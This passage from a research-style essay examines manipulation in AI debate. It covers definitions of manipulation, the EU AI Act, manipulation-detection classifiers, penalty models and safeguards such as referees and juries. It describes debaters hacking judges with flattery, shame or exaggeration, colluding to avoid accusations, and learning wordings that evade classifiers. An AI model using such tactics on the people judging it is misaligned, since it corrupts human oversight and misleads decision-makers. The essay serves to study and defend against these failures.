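Mathematics is a good subject for measuring judge hacking because the answers are known, but it leaves little room for emotional manipulation. A critic can call an error catastrophic in capital letters, but it is unlikely to sway the judge by describing a flood or suggesting that a decent judge would be ashamed to accept the proof. The Old Bailey trials left more room for emotional manipulation, but the juror was a model and the prosecutor had no opponent. None of these experiments trained two opposing debaters on a question that a frightened or sympathetic person had to decide.

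The protection a critic gives in mathematics may not carry over to such questions. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning when a question has no clear right answer. Their judge could check a quibble by reworking the steps of the solution, and most quibbles failed to win a majority, but an official who feels ashamed has no calculation to check.

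## Whether people and classifiers can recognise manipulation

Even if the official gives in to an appeal to shame, another person or a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) could read the transcript afterwards and mark the appeal as manipulation. Either one needs a standard for what counts as manipulation, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

### Doing without a full definition

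Anne Barnhill, whose 2014 definition is close to Noggle's, has since argued that practical work doesn't have to wait for agreement on a definition. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's 2022 book, Barnhill recommends identifying the feature that made people call an influence manipulative, then asking whether that feature is a problem in the circumstances.

One of Barnhill's examples is a 2018 advert from Donald Trump's political team that showed a caravan of Central American migrants alongside clips of a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. On Noggle's account, the advert isn't manipulative if its makers sincerely thought the fear it caused was appropriate, so a critic would have to find out what they believed. On Barnhill's approach, the critic can object directly that one man's crimes are very weak evidence about a group of people who have nothing to do with him.

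Barnhill also worries that a strict definition would lead people to ignore harmful influence that falls outside it. For example, the prosecutor who orders a convenient forensic test probably isn't manipulating the judge, but half the people she convicts are innocent.

Barnhill suggests asking whether an influence is covert, whether it misleads without containing anything false, whether it overloads people with information, and whether it plays on a weakness. Some of these questions are fairly easy to answer about the dam debate. An engineer can see at once that the jargon adds nothing. Barnhill's question about emotions is harder, because answering it means deciding whether they are appropriate "and according to whom". This approach breaks the disagreement about manipulation into smaller ones, some of which a reader can settle by looking at the text.

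The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that one definition can cover everything. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), he warns that a legal right against manipulation could be too vague or too broad. He would start by prohibiting the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough because it only has to pick out the forms of manipulation that governments ought to regulate.

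In *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (American Academy of Sciences and Letters, 2026), Sunstein demonstrated manipulation to his interviewer. He said that he had worked on his book for 15 years, that he had two children and two dogs, and that he didn't know how he would cope if people disliked the book. He then pointed out that this was manipulation, which he defined as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. The example is easy to recognise as manipulation, even though nothing about it is hidden and it isn't obvious that it tricks anyone. People can apparently agree about a clear case without a definition that fits it.

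Unclear cases are more of a problem. At the start of the same book, Sunstein asks which of eight practices are manipulative, including frightening pictures on cigarette packets and a campaign advert that sets an opponent's accurate but out-of-context quotations to terrifying music. Prohibiting only the worst practices postpones these questions, but a debater barred from the obvious tricks may turn to practices like these.

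### The definition in EU law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act contains a working definition of manipulation that authorities already have to apply. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold. The table splits the third condition in two because each half needs different evidence.

| Element | How the Commission reads it | Can a reader observe it in a debate transcript? |
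|---|---|---|
| Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | This covers both providers and deployers of the system | No, but the developers know |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Subliminal techniques work outside awareness, manipulative ones typically exploit biases or vulnerabilities, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information | Partly. Praise is visible, but the falsity of a figure may not be |
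| The aim or effect is to impair people's ability to make an informed decision | The impairment must be substantial. People need to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and other relevant information | Only indirectly, for instance if the official's questions reveal a misunderstanding |
| People make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made | The technique must plausibly be the cause | No. A changed vote is a clue, but good arguments also change votes |
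| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can fall on other people | No. It depends on the real state of the dam |

Much of this suits AI debate. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, and the Commission mentions that a system might learn manipulative techniques because they can exploit reinforcement learning from human feedback. The residents of the valley would count among the people harmed. Authorities only have to prove that a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the group it targets, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. If the manipulation is personalised, they can instead consider its likely effect on a particular person, which would help when a debater uses the drowning of the official's brother to persuade the official.

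The requirement of harm fits less well. Suppose a debater flatters the official into moving everyone. If the dam's risk is 1 in 100, the flattery may have done no significant harm, but if the risk is 1 in 10,000, 4,000 people have had to leave their homes for very little reason. A developer would want to discourage the flattery in both cases. A regulator has a reason to be more selective, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission interprets the prohibitions narrowly partly for this reason.

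Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 29* (2024), common and lawful advertising practices aren't harmful manipulation in themselves. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines suggest that a system may appeal to emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information.

The vivid flood account passes that test when the debater also gives the risk figure. But taken literally, the test would also let the debater offer the account alone as a reason to think the risk is high, since every word of it is accurate. The European Commission does, however, cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. A reader who applies that ruling to the flood account has to ask what it is meant to prove as well as whether it is true.

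### Learning from labelled examples

Developers can ask people to label examples and then train a classifier to imitate the labels, instead of writing a definition. Researchers did this with propaganda before they did it with manipulative conversation. A task in the 2020 round of SemEval, a recurring competition for language-processing systems, was to find 14 propaganda techniques, including loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear, in news articles.

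Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts for *MentalManip*. They defined mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Three students read each dialogue and decided whether it contained manipulation. If they thought it did, they could choose from 11 techniques, including shaming, intimidation, evasion and playing the victim. They could also name the weakness the manipulator targeted, such as naivety or low self-esteem.

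In 2,915 of the dialogues, or 73%, all three students agreed on whether there was manipulation. On average, two students agreed on roughly 82% of the dialogues, compared with about 55% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.596. Wang and colleagues call this moderate agreement and say they expected it because judgments of manipulation are very subjective.

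They then tested several models. The table covers only the dialogues on which all three students agreed, which should be the easier ones. I calculated the last column from the paper's other results.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Manipulative dialogues it caught | Other dialogues it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 65.7% | 68% | about 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 72.4% | 79% | about 43% |
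| RoBERTa, trained on the dialogues | 76.6% | 90% | about 54% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on the dialogues | 76.8% | 84% | about 38% |
| Flagging everything | 69% | 100% | 100% |

The best classifier was only about eight percentage points more accurate than flagging everything. That comparison slightly understates the classifier's ability, because the researchers deliberately collected dialogues likely to contain manipulation. But the classifier also marked legitimate passages as manipulative, which is a serious problem regardless of the comparison.

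False flags matter even more when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 debate speeches are manipulative and a classifier performs as well as the trained Llama model. It would correctly flag about 84 speeches and wrongly flag about 342, so four out of five flags would be mistakes. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem while building the collection. They ran GPT-4 Turbo over a much larger set of film dialogues and checked 1,378 that it had flagged, but only 464 of those contained manipulation.

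Strong emotion doesn't seem to be a useful sign of manipulation, since joy and anger were the two most common emotions in both the manipulative and the non-manipulative dialogues. The models also tended to mistake swearing and general rudeness for manipulation. In a separate test on 899 non-manipulative dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312, and the smallest Llama 2 model flagged all but four. These results give some reason to worry that a classifier would flag a vivid and accurate account of a flood, but they don't show how often, because the test didn't focus on arguments that were emotional but fair.

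Identifying the technique was harder than detecting manipulation. When GPT-4 Turbo labelled a dialogue as shaming or belittlement, the students' labels matched 47% of the time, compared with 20% for rationalisation. A developer who wanted to discourage only appeals to shame couldn't have relied on labels like these.

Current models are far more capable than the ones in this test and would probably make fewer mistakes, but the students would still disagree with each other. If two careful readers disagree about nearly one dialogue in five, a classifier that matches one of them perfectly will disagree with the other just as often.

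The choice of examples also matters. According to *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), films often follow tropes and may not reflect everyday conversation. It introduces MultiManip, a collection of reality show conversations that may involve several people. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduces ReaMent, a collection of 5,000 dialogues from web videos with the hesitations and interruptions of real speech, and mentions LegalCon, which contains 1,038 courtroom dialogues. LegalCon is probably the closest of these to AI debate, since people in court argue in front of someone who has to decide.

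The definition behind the labels is a bigger obstacle than the setting. ReaMent uses the same definition as *MentalManip*, including the phrase about the manipulator's benefit. Every speech in a debate is an attempt to change the judge's perception for the speaker's benefit, so the definition, read literally, covers even the fair comparison with an earlier dam failure. The students presumably excluded harmless cases by relying on their sense of what is normal between friends, couples or colleagues. Someone labelling debates would need a similar sense of what is normal for an advocate, and the disagreements between courts suggest that people don't fully share one.

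*DarkBench* (2025) tests chatbots for manipulative design instead of testing whether a classifier can detect it. Its 660 prompts cover six categories: brand bias, user retention, sycophancy, treating the chatbot as human, harmful content, and "sneaking", where the chatbot changes the meaning of a text it is supposed to rephrase. Fourteen models answered the prompts, other models judged the replies, and humans reviewed samples. Sycophancy is relevant to the debater who praises the official, but the test is mostly about how a company's product treats its users. A judge has an advantage in the sneaking category because the original text is available for comparison.

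People who read debates don't clearly do better than these classifiers, since only 30% of judges in the detective-story debates could name the side that had used a trick.

### What a transcript leaves out

Some of these mistakes come from poor classifiers or vague definitions, but others would remain even with a perfect reader. Imagine debates about two dams, in each of which a debater says that the risk of failure this winter is 1 in 100 and vividly describes what a flood would do. That figure is the best available estimate for the first dam, but the best estimate for the second is 1 in 10,000, so the debater has exaggerated the risk a hundredfold.

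The two speeches can be identical word for word. A classifier given only the text must give them the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them. Its accuracy on a set of such pairs would be exactly 50%, however capable it was.

The missing inspection report raises the same problem, and it is harder to check because there is no suspicious number to look up. One debater may deliberately leave out a report while another has none to mention because nobody has inspected the dam, and their speeches may be identical. Flagging every speech that doesn't mention an inspection would catch the first debater, but it would also punish the second, which left nothing out.

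A transcript also contains the opponent's speeches, so if the opponent quotes the report, the reader learns that it exists. This helps a lot when the reader can check the quotation. If the opponent only asserts that the real risk is 1 in 10,000, the reader has two confidently stated figures and no way to choose between them, as the official did at the start.

A classifier might also pick up indirect signs of exaggeration, perhaps more superlatives or fewer details about where figures come from. These signs could be useful in a fixed set of transcripts, but they only show how exaggerators happen to write, and a debater could learn to exaggerate in a plain and careful style.

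### Judging technique, effect and fidelity

Someone who calls a speech manipulative may be judging its technique, its effect on the reader, or how accurately it represents the evidence. Arguments about detecting manipulation are clearer when people say which they mean.

Judging **technique** requires the text, a list of techniques, and some knowledge of what is normal in the setting. The students who read film dialogues were making this kind of judgement. It works fairly well for "a decent official would be ashamed to hesitate", because the fault is in the wording. It works less well for fear, because the label "appeal to fear" fits both accurate and exaggerated warnings.

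Judging **effect** requires readers, usually many. The official's vote may change after a speech for many reasons, so researchers need to show one group the speech with the suspected trick and another group the same speech without it. If the trick moves verdicts by nine percentage points, about as much as in the detective stories, they would need roughly 480 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Nobody will do that for every speech, but developers could do it for a habit that turns up in thousands of debates. They could also poll a model judge much more cheaply, though the result might not hold for people.

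The researchers need to measure the effect and also know what readers would conclude if they understood all the relevant evidence. The EU's definition requires roughly the same knowledge when it mentions an informed decision, so an authority can't apply that part just by measuring how far people moved.

Judging **fidelity** requires the evidence itself. For the dam, this would include the engineers' estimate, the inspection report, and ideally a record of which documents the debater had seen. A reader with this file can immediately tell the two dams apart and see that the speech omits the report. They don't need to know what the debater intended, but they do have to decide which omitted facts matter, since no speech can mention everything.

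Fidelity is easiest to judge when developers control the evidence, as in the experiments where debaters quoted from a hidden story and a program checked the quotations. It is much harder to judge on the questions AI debate is meant to help with. If nobody has a reliable estimate of the dam's risk, a reader can check whether a debater reports the available evidence fairly, but not whether its conclusion is right.

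These judgments can differ even for a single sentence. "99 chances in 100 that it holds" is faithful to the best estimate, and a reader looking for suspicious techniques might easily pass over it. Whether it misleads can be tested by comparing officials who read it with officials who read "1 chance in 100 that it fails". If the first group is more likely to put the risk below 1 in 200, the wording has misled some of them.

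The appeal to shame is different because it contains no figure to check and its fault is visible without an experiment. If an experiment found that the remark changed nobody's vote, someone who cares only about effect would have no complaint, but Akbulut and colleagues would still object because they count manipulation as a harm whether or not it succeeds.

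## Designing penalties that spare legitimate rhetoric

Developers who want to train flattery or shaming out of a debater have to rely on readers and classifiers that make mistakes. The simplest approach is to deduct a fixed amount from the debater's reward whenever one of them flags a speech as manipulative. If the deduction is too small, manipulation still increases the debater's reward, but if it is too large, the debater also gives up honest rhetoric, such as the accurate flood account that accompanies the risk figure, because false flags reduce its reward more than the rhetoric increases it.

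### A simple model

Suppose a debater receives a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. It can give a plain speech, add honest rhetoric, or add a manipulative trick. A plain speech wins with probability *w*. Honest rhetoric adds *h* to that probability, and a manipulative trick adds *g*. A detector, either a person or a classifier, flags some share of each kind of speech, and each flag reduces the debater's reward by λ.

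| Speech | Chance of winning | Share flagged | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | *w* | *p* | *w* − λ*p* |
| With honest rhetoric | *w* + *h* | *f* | *w* + *h* − λ*f* |
| With manipulation | *w* + *g* | *t* | *w* + *g* − λ*t* |

Manipulation earns less than plain speech if *g* is smaller than λ(*t* − *p*), and honest rhetoric earns more than plain speech if *h* is larger than λ(*f* − *p*). If the detector flags plain speech least often, the penalty deters manipulation and leaves rhetoric worthwhile only when

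*g*/(*t* − *p*) < λ < *h*/(*f* − *p*).

Suppose *g* and *h* are both 0.086, *t* = 0.30, *p* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.20. The lower limit is then 0.086/0.25, or about 0.34, and the upper limit is 0.086/0.15, or about 0.57. The 0.086 is the average effect of the tricks in Liu and colleagues' detective stories, and 0.30 is the share of their readers who correctly named the side using a trick. The other values are guesses, and so is the assumption that honest rhetoric works as well as a trick.

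| Penalty | Manipulation compared with plain speech | Honest rhetoric compared with plain speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +3.6 points | +5.6 points |
| 0.4 | −1.4 points | +2.6 points |
| 0.6 | −6.4 points | −0.4 points |

Even a penalty of 0.4, which is within the workable range, removes about 70% of what honest rhetoric gains. If the detector flags 35% of honest rhetoric, the upper limit on the penalty falls to 0.29 and no penalty works. When manipulation and honest rhetoric are equally effective, a workable penalty exists only if the detector flags manipulation more often. When manipulation is more effective, the detector has to distinguish the two even more reliably. With the original flag rates, no penalty works once manipulation adds more than about 14 points.

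The figure for *p* may also be too generous. Nearly half of the people who read an untreated detective debate thought they noticed bias. If they blamed the two sides equally often, they would flag each debater about 25% of the time, even though neither had used a trick. The penalty would then have to exceed 1.7, which is more than a win is worth.

If a debater could replace a trick with equally effective honest rhetoric, a tiny penalty would be enough to make it do so, because the detector flags honest rhetoric less often. But a debater on the wrong side may have nothing honest and vivid to say. If the dam's risk is 1 in 100, the debater arguing that it is below 1 in 200 has few facts to dramatise.

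Making the detector flag more speeches doesn't solve the problem, because it would flag more honest rhetoric along with more manipulation. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes, and *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling debate judges this way. Under the theory's simplest assumptions (normal distributions with equal spread), a detector that caught 50% of manipulative speeches instead of 30% would also flag about 38% of honest rhetoric. The penalty would then have to lie between 0.23 and 0.35, so developers could use a smaller penalty but would have even less room for error in setting it.

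### False accusations

Adding one debater's penalty to the other's reward keeps their combined reward fixed, as it normally is in debate, but gives each debater a reason to accuse an honest opponent. Suppose an accusation raises the chance of a flag on a plain speech from 5% to 15%. With a penalty of 0.4, the accuser gains 0.04 on average, which is more than the 0.026 it would gain from honest rhetoric.

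If nobody receives the fine, the debaters' combined reward shrinks whenever the detector flags a speech. Both then benefit from fewer flags, and two copies of the same model might learn never to accuse each other. Irving and colleagues rejected a bonus for seeming honest partly because of a similar risk of collusion.

Developers could keep giving the fine to the opponent but charge the opponent a fee, *c*, for each accusation that fails. Suppose a referee upholds 30% of the accusations against manipulative speeches and 20% of those against honest rhetoric. With a fine of 0.4, a false accusation loses on average if 0.8*c* is more than 0.2 × 0.4, so *c* must be above 0.10. A true accusation is worth making only if 0.7*c* is less than 0.3 × 0.4, so *c* must be below about 0.17.

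Penalizing debaters too heavily for warning the judge protects manipulators. For example, a rule might let a debater tell the judge to stop reading its opponent, but leave that debater with only a 25% chance of winning. This would discourage false alarms, but a debater whose opponent really was manipulating the judge would lose three times out of four even if it gave the warning in time.

### Subtler manipulation

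A penalty also changes what debaters say. Suppose a classifier recognises appeals to shame mostly by words such as "ashamed" and "decent". During training, the debater earns the most reward for wordings that keep their effect without triggering the classifier. With a penalty of 0.4, a trick that adds 8.6 points raises the debater's net reward again once its flag rate falls below 26.5%, so a slight drop from 30% is enough.

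Raising the penalty gives only temporary protection. If the flag rate falls to 15%, the penalty must be above 0.86, well past the point where honest rhetoric stops increasing the debater's expected reward. Courts have the same problem with lawyers who find new ways to make arguments that judges have banned. Developers can slow this evasion by updating the classifier, or by keeping a second one out of training and using it only to check what the debater has learned. The second classifier helps only if it recognises the new wording.

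### Other measures

A fine isn't the only option. Developers can also change what the judge reads, how the judge decides, or who the judge is.

| Measure | What it can stop | Cost to legitimate speech | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and checklists for the judge | Irrelevant appeals | Small, though a judge may overlook a good point that isn't on the list | Indirect, mostly from medicine |
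| Objections by the opponent | Tricks that the opponent notices | Words spent on objections and on answering false ones | A theoretical result for one version |
| A separate referee | Tricks that the referee removes before the judge reads them | Honest passages that the referee removes by mistake | Indirect, from experiments with courtroom judges |
| Quotations that a program checks | Invented evidence | Small if there are documents to quote | Successful debate experiments used it together with other rules |
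| Length limits | Padding and long lists of claims | Explanations of subtle errors | Kenton and colleagues found that a limit on the critic kept training stable |
| Neutral restatement | Flattery, jargon and loaded wording | Detail that conveys how much is at stake | Indirect, from experiments on wording |
| A mixed panel of judges | Tricks that work on only some of the judges | None directly | Voting helped people in one experiment, with little gain for models |
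| A cooling-off interval | Passing fear or shame | None, but verdicts take longer | Unclear |
| Rewards based on known answers | Habits that win votes without improving verdicts | Small if the test questions resemble the real ones | Known answers reveal judge hacking, but only where they exist |

### Helping the judge decide

Courts have relied heavily on telling judges and jurors what to ignore. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, gave American trial judges reasoning problems and legal cases. They concluded that judges mostly decide by intuition and only sometimes override it with deliberate reasoning. In one experiment, a preposterous demand for $10 million at a settlement conference influenced the damages the judges awarded.

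Guthrie and colleagues recommend encouraging deliberation through more time, written reasons, better training, and checklists. The checklist evidence they cite comes from medicine, where an online reminder system reduced unsafe diagnostic workups from 45.2% to 32.7%. They warn that checklists can make decisions mechanical, and that judges sometimes consider only a few of the listed factors. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that judges in AI debate assess the evidence, the logic, and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict, but they say this still needs testing.

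For the dam, the official might use a checklist to record which of the two questions each argument bears on, where its facts come from, and whether the other side answered it. The official would then have to notice that the appeal to shame has no bearing on the risk. But if developers used the same checklist throughout training, debaters could learn merely to satisfy it, for instance by attaching a source to every claim whether or not the source supports it.

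Written reasons may help with some questions more than others. Guthrie and colleagues cite research in which people who gave reasons were better at estimating the length of the Amazon but worse at guessing which advertisement others would prefer. Estimating the dam's risk is more like estimating the length of a river, but weighing a flood against an evacuation isn't quite like either task.

Feedback is more promising. Guthrie and colleagues compare courtroom judges to emergency doctors, who rarely find out what happened to their patients, and contrast them with tennis players, who see at once where the ball lands. A judge of AI debates could practise on questions with known answers and learn immediately which arguments had fooled them, but this would only prepare them for tricks similar to those in the practice debates.

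An instruction to set feelings aside is probably not enough. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) ran experiments with real judges on cases about matters such as immigration, medical marijuana and credit card debt. They conclude that judges' feelings about the people in a case influence their decisions, although judges take an oath to ignore such feelings. In a later review, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) also find that judges rely heavily on intuition.

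The legal scholar Maroney, in *Why Choose?*, objects that the 2015 article presents a false choice between emotion and reason. In Maroney's view, the experiments show that liking or disliking someone can sway a ruling, but they don't show how emotion in general affects judges. In the dam example, a debater who praises the official just before the verdict is trying to be liked, so the 2015 results are a reason to worry about such praise. They are much weaker evidence against describing the flood, because the official's fear is of the flood and has nothing to do with who describes it.

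Paying judges for accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. The readers of the detective stories earned a bonus for naming the culprit, but the tricks still swayed them.

It is also unclear how much a cooling-off interval would help. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that judges rule on important evidence only after a recess, because people under time pressure rely more on intuition. But *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether more time to reflect helps or hurts after accounting for the training data lost to slower judging. In the detective stories, readers had to spend a minimum time on each speech, which slowed their reading but gave them no break before the verdict.

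A delay before the decision would probably work better against shame than against a false belief. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, over a third of the change in people's views remained after a month, so an official who waited a night before deciding would still believe most of what the debater had told them.

### Objections and referees

Developers can also give the opponent more power. In one protocol from *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on up to a small fraction ε of questions, but he must commit to a rule for choosing which ones. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that would survive errors on that fraction of questions. Developers could enforce the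 limit by saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it which answers it would overrule in a random sample of questions.

A reader of the post objects that the questions relevant to any one topic may be a tiny fraction of all questions. If fewer than 1 question in 100 is about dams and ε is 1%, Bob could overrule every answer Alice needs to discuss the dam. A reply in the same thread proposes raising ε until the debates stop making progress, then lowering it slightly. This keeps the method useful but doesn't guarantee its safety.

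An ordinary debate could use a simpler version in which each debater may object only once. Neither would want to waste its objection on a quibble, but a debater could use several tricks, knowing its opponent could object to only one.

Someone else still has to rule on the objection, ideally not the person who decides the debate. Guthrie and colleagues recommend dividing these jobs in court. If one judge handles the settlement talks and another sets the damages, the second never hears the demand for $10 million. They acknowledge that assigning two judges to every case could be expensive. A model could referee AI debates more cheaply, but debaters might learn to exploit its errors too.

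A referee can delete a manipulative passage instead of fining the debater. If the referee in the model removes 30% of tricks and 20% of honest rhetoric, a trick adds 6.0 points on average and honest rhetoric adds 6.9. Deletion is gentler than a fine because honest rhetoric never leaves a debater worse off than plain speech, apart from the wasted words. But it doesn't deter manipulation, because debaters still gain on average from using a trick that is sometimes deleted. Its main advantage is that the official doesn't have to try to forget a passage they have already read.

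### Restating the arguments

Developers could also have another model rewrite both sides' speeches in plain words before the judge reads them. The rewrite would remove the praise and the appeal to shame, replace "phreatic surface" with "water level inside the dam", and state the risk in the same form for both sides.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this could work. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, restating the options corrected people's bad choice between gambles. Liu and colleagues did roughly the opposite when they rewrote one side's speeches to add a trick. A restatement that perfectly reversed those changes should remove the trick's advantage, but a real one might miss part of the trick or add its own bias.

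Restating speeches in plain words can't recover the missing inspection report or make a false claim true. It can also remove too much, since unemotional wording can hide how much is at stake. To avoid this, the official could read the restated speeches first, record an estimate of the risk, and then read the originals before deciding whether to move the residents. The flood account then couldn't change the estimate.

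### Mixed panels

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata discuss juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three researchers show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue on theoretical grounds that juries of different kinds of judges could reduce the risk. They also warn that a jury won't help if its members share the same bias.

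In the penalty model, diverse judges make it easier to deter tricks without deterring honest rhetoric. Suppose three judges vote independently and, without any rhetoric, each is equally likely to choose either side. If a trick raises only one judge's chance of voting for the debater by 8.6 percentage points, it raises the debater's chance of winning the majority by 4.3 points. If honest rhetoric has the same effect on all three judges, it raises that chance by 12.8 points. With the original flag rates, any penalty from about 0.17 to 0.85 would then deter the trick and spare the rhetoric, a much wider range than with one judge. But if the trick also works on all three judges, it helps the debater as much as the rhetoric does.

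A panel of models may share more mistakes than developers expect. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. In the paper's formula, the variance of the error for a jury of *K* judges is proportional to [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]/*K*, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. If ρ is 0.8, a jury of three has 87% of the variance of one judge, and a jury of seven has 83%.

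Carro and colleagues tested several of the questions that Voudouris and colleagues had left open. Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three. The researchers also let people discuss the debate with two language models. The participants' accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, but neither gain was statistically significant.

These experiments measured average accuracy on fixed claims. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial that a jury also withstand the worst claims a debater could steer it towards. A jury that does well on ordinary debates might still have a weakness that a debater would find in training.

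### Using known answers

When developers know the right answers, they can check a judge's rewards against them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that they can't safely skip this check when a model judges answers without a reference solution. Using such judgments as a training reward assumes that they track correctness, but Zhou finds that they don't.

Developers could also use questions with known answers to decide what to penalise. They could run the same debates with and without a rhetorical move, giving it to the right side in some and the wrong side in others. Suppose accurate comparisons with past cases raise the right side's win rate by 10 percentage points and the wrong side's by only 2. If the right side uses them in half the debates and the wrong side in the other half, verdicts become 4 points more accurate overall. A compliment that raises either side's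 win rate by 5 points doesn't improve accuracy. Developers could then penalise compliments and allow comparisons without having to agree on a definition of manipulation.

This approach depends on finding suitable test questions, but the mathematics problems that Kenton and colleagues used leave little room for emotional appeals. The practical question about the dam may have no known answer, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much risk justifies moving 4,000 residents.

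### Two sets of rules for the dam debate

Two invented sets of rules show how these choices affect the eight moves. The style rules can be applied using only the text of a speech. A classifier penalizes any speech that contains emotive description, a remark about the judge, or an unexplained technical term.

To enforce the evidence rules, the referee needs the case file, including the engineers' estimate and the inspection report. The referee penalizes a debater for leaving out a document that undermines its claim, stating a risk in a form that obscures whether it exceeds the threshold, or offering something as evidence on a question it doesn't bear on. Debaters may otherwise write however they like.

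| Move | Style rules | Evidence rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk figure with a vivid, accurate flood account | Fine (false flag) | No fine (correct) |
| 2. Flood account alone, as a reason to think the risk is high | Fine (correct) | Fine (correct) |
| 3. "99 chances in 100 that it holds" | No fine (miss) | Fine (correct) |
| 4. Leaving out the inspection report | No fine (miss if the opponent has no copy) | Fine (false flag if the opponent has a copy) |
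| 5. Technical vocabulary that adds nothing | Fine (correct) | No fine (miss) |
| 6. "A decent official would be ashamed to hesitate" | Fine (correct) | No fine (miss) |
| 7. Praise just before the verdict | Fine (probably correct) | No fine (probably a miss) |
| 8. Fair comparison with an earlier failure | No fine unless the description is vivid (then a false flag) | No fine (correct) |

A debater trained under the style rules would learn to sound dry and choose its facts selectively, while one trained under the evidence rules would learn to report the facts fairly and flatter the official. The style rules do less harm on the factual question, because a vivid description adds no evidence about the risk. But on the practical question, they would keep the official from learning what a flood or an evacuation would be like.

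Developers could add a narrow ban on remarks about the judge to the evidence rules. The ban would cover shaming or praising the judge but not using jargon, which the opponent could translate. Honest debaters hardly ever need to mention the judge, so the ban would produce few false flags and could carry a heavy penalty. A debater could get around it by writing "no decent person would hesitate", so the referee would have to consider whom a remark is aimed at as well as whom it mentions.

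### Answering rhetoric with rhetoric

Someone might object that honest debaters need rhetoric because their opponents will use it. Suppose one debater describes the flood so vividly that the official can think of nothing else. The other could reply with a figure for relocation costs, but the official may take the evacuation more seriously after reading about the 85-year-old who would have to leave the house she was born in.

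The penalty model supports this objection. Suppose the detector flags 35% of honest rhetoric and the penalty is 0.3. Manipulation still earns 1.1 points more than plain speech, but honest rhetoric earns 0.4 points less. Debaters with good material would stop using rhetoric, while those who relied on tricks would keep using them. In the earlier example of officials judging many dams, verdicts were less accurate when only the wrong side used a trick than when both sides did, so a badly chosen penalty could make verdicts less accurate than no penalty would.

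Khan and colleagues' results also count against discouraging persuasion in general, because model judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive.

The objection doesn't justify every kind of reply. The resident's distress is a real harm of moving people, so describing it helps the official weigh that harm against the flood. Answering one compliment to the official with another doesn't help with that comparison.

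Developers would do better to judge rhetoric in a reply by whether it is relevant and accurate, as in any other speech, than to reduce the penalty for it. Almost anything a debater says after its opponent's first speech can pass as a reply, so the second speaker would get the reduced penalty in every turn.

A very large penalty would avoid the imbalance if it deterred both sides equally. If the detector still flags 35% of honest rhetoric, a penalty of 0.5 makes both manipulation and honest rhetoric worse than plain speech. That might be acceptable on the factual question. But if a debater finds a trick that the detector flags only 15% of the time, the trick still earns 3.6 points more than plain speech. An honest debater who answers it with honest rhetoric would score 6.4 points less on average than with plain speech.
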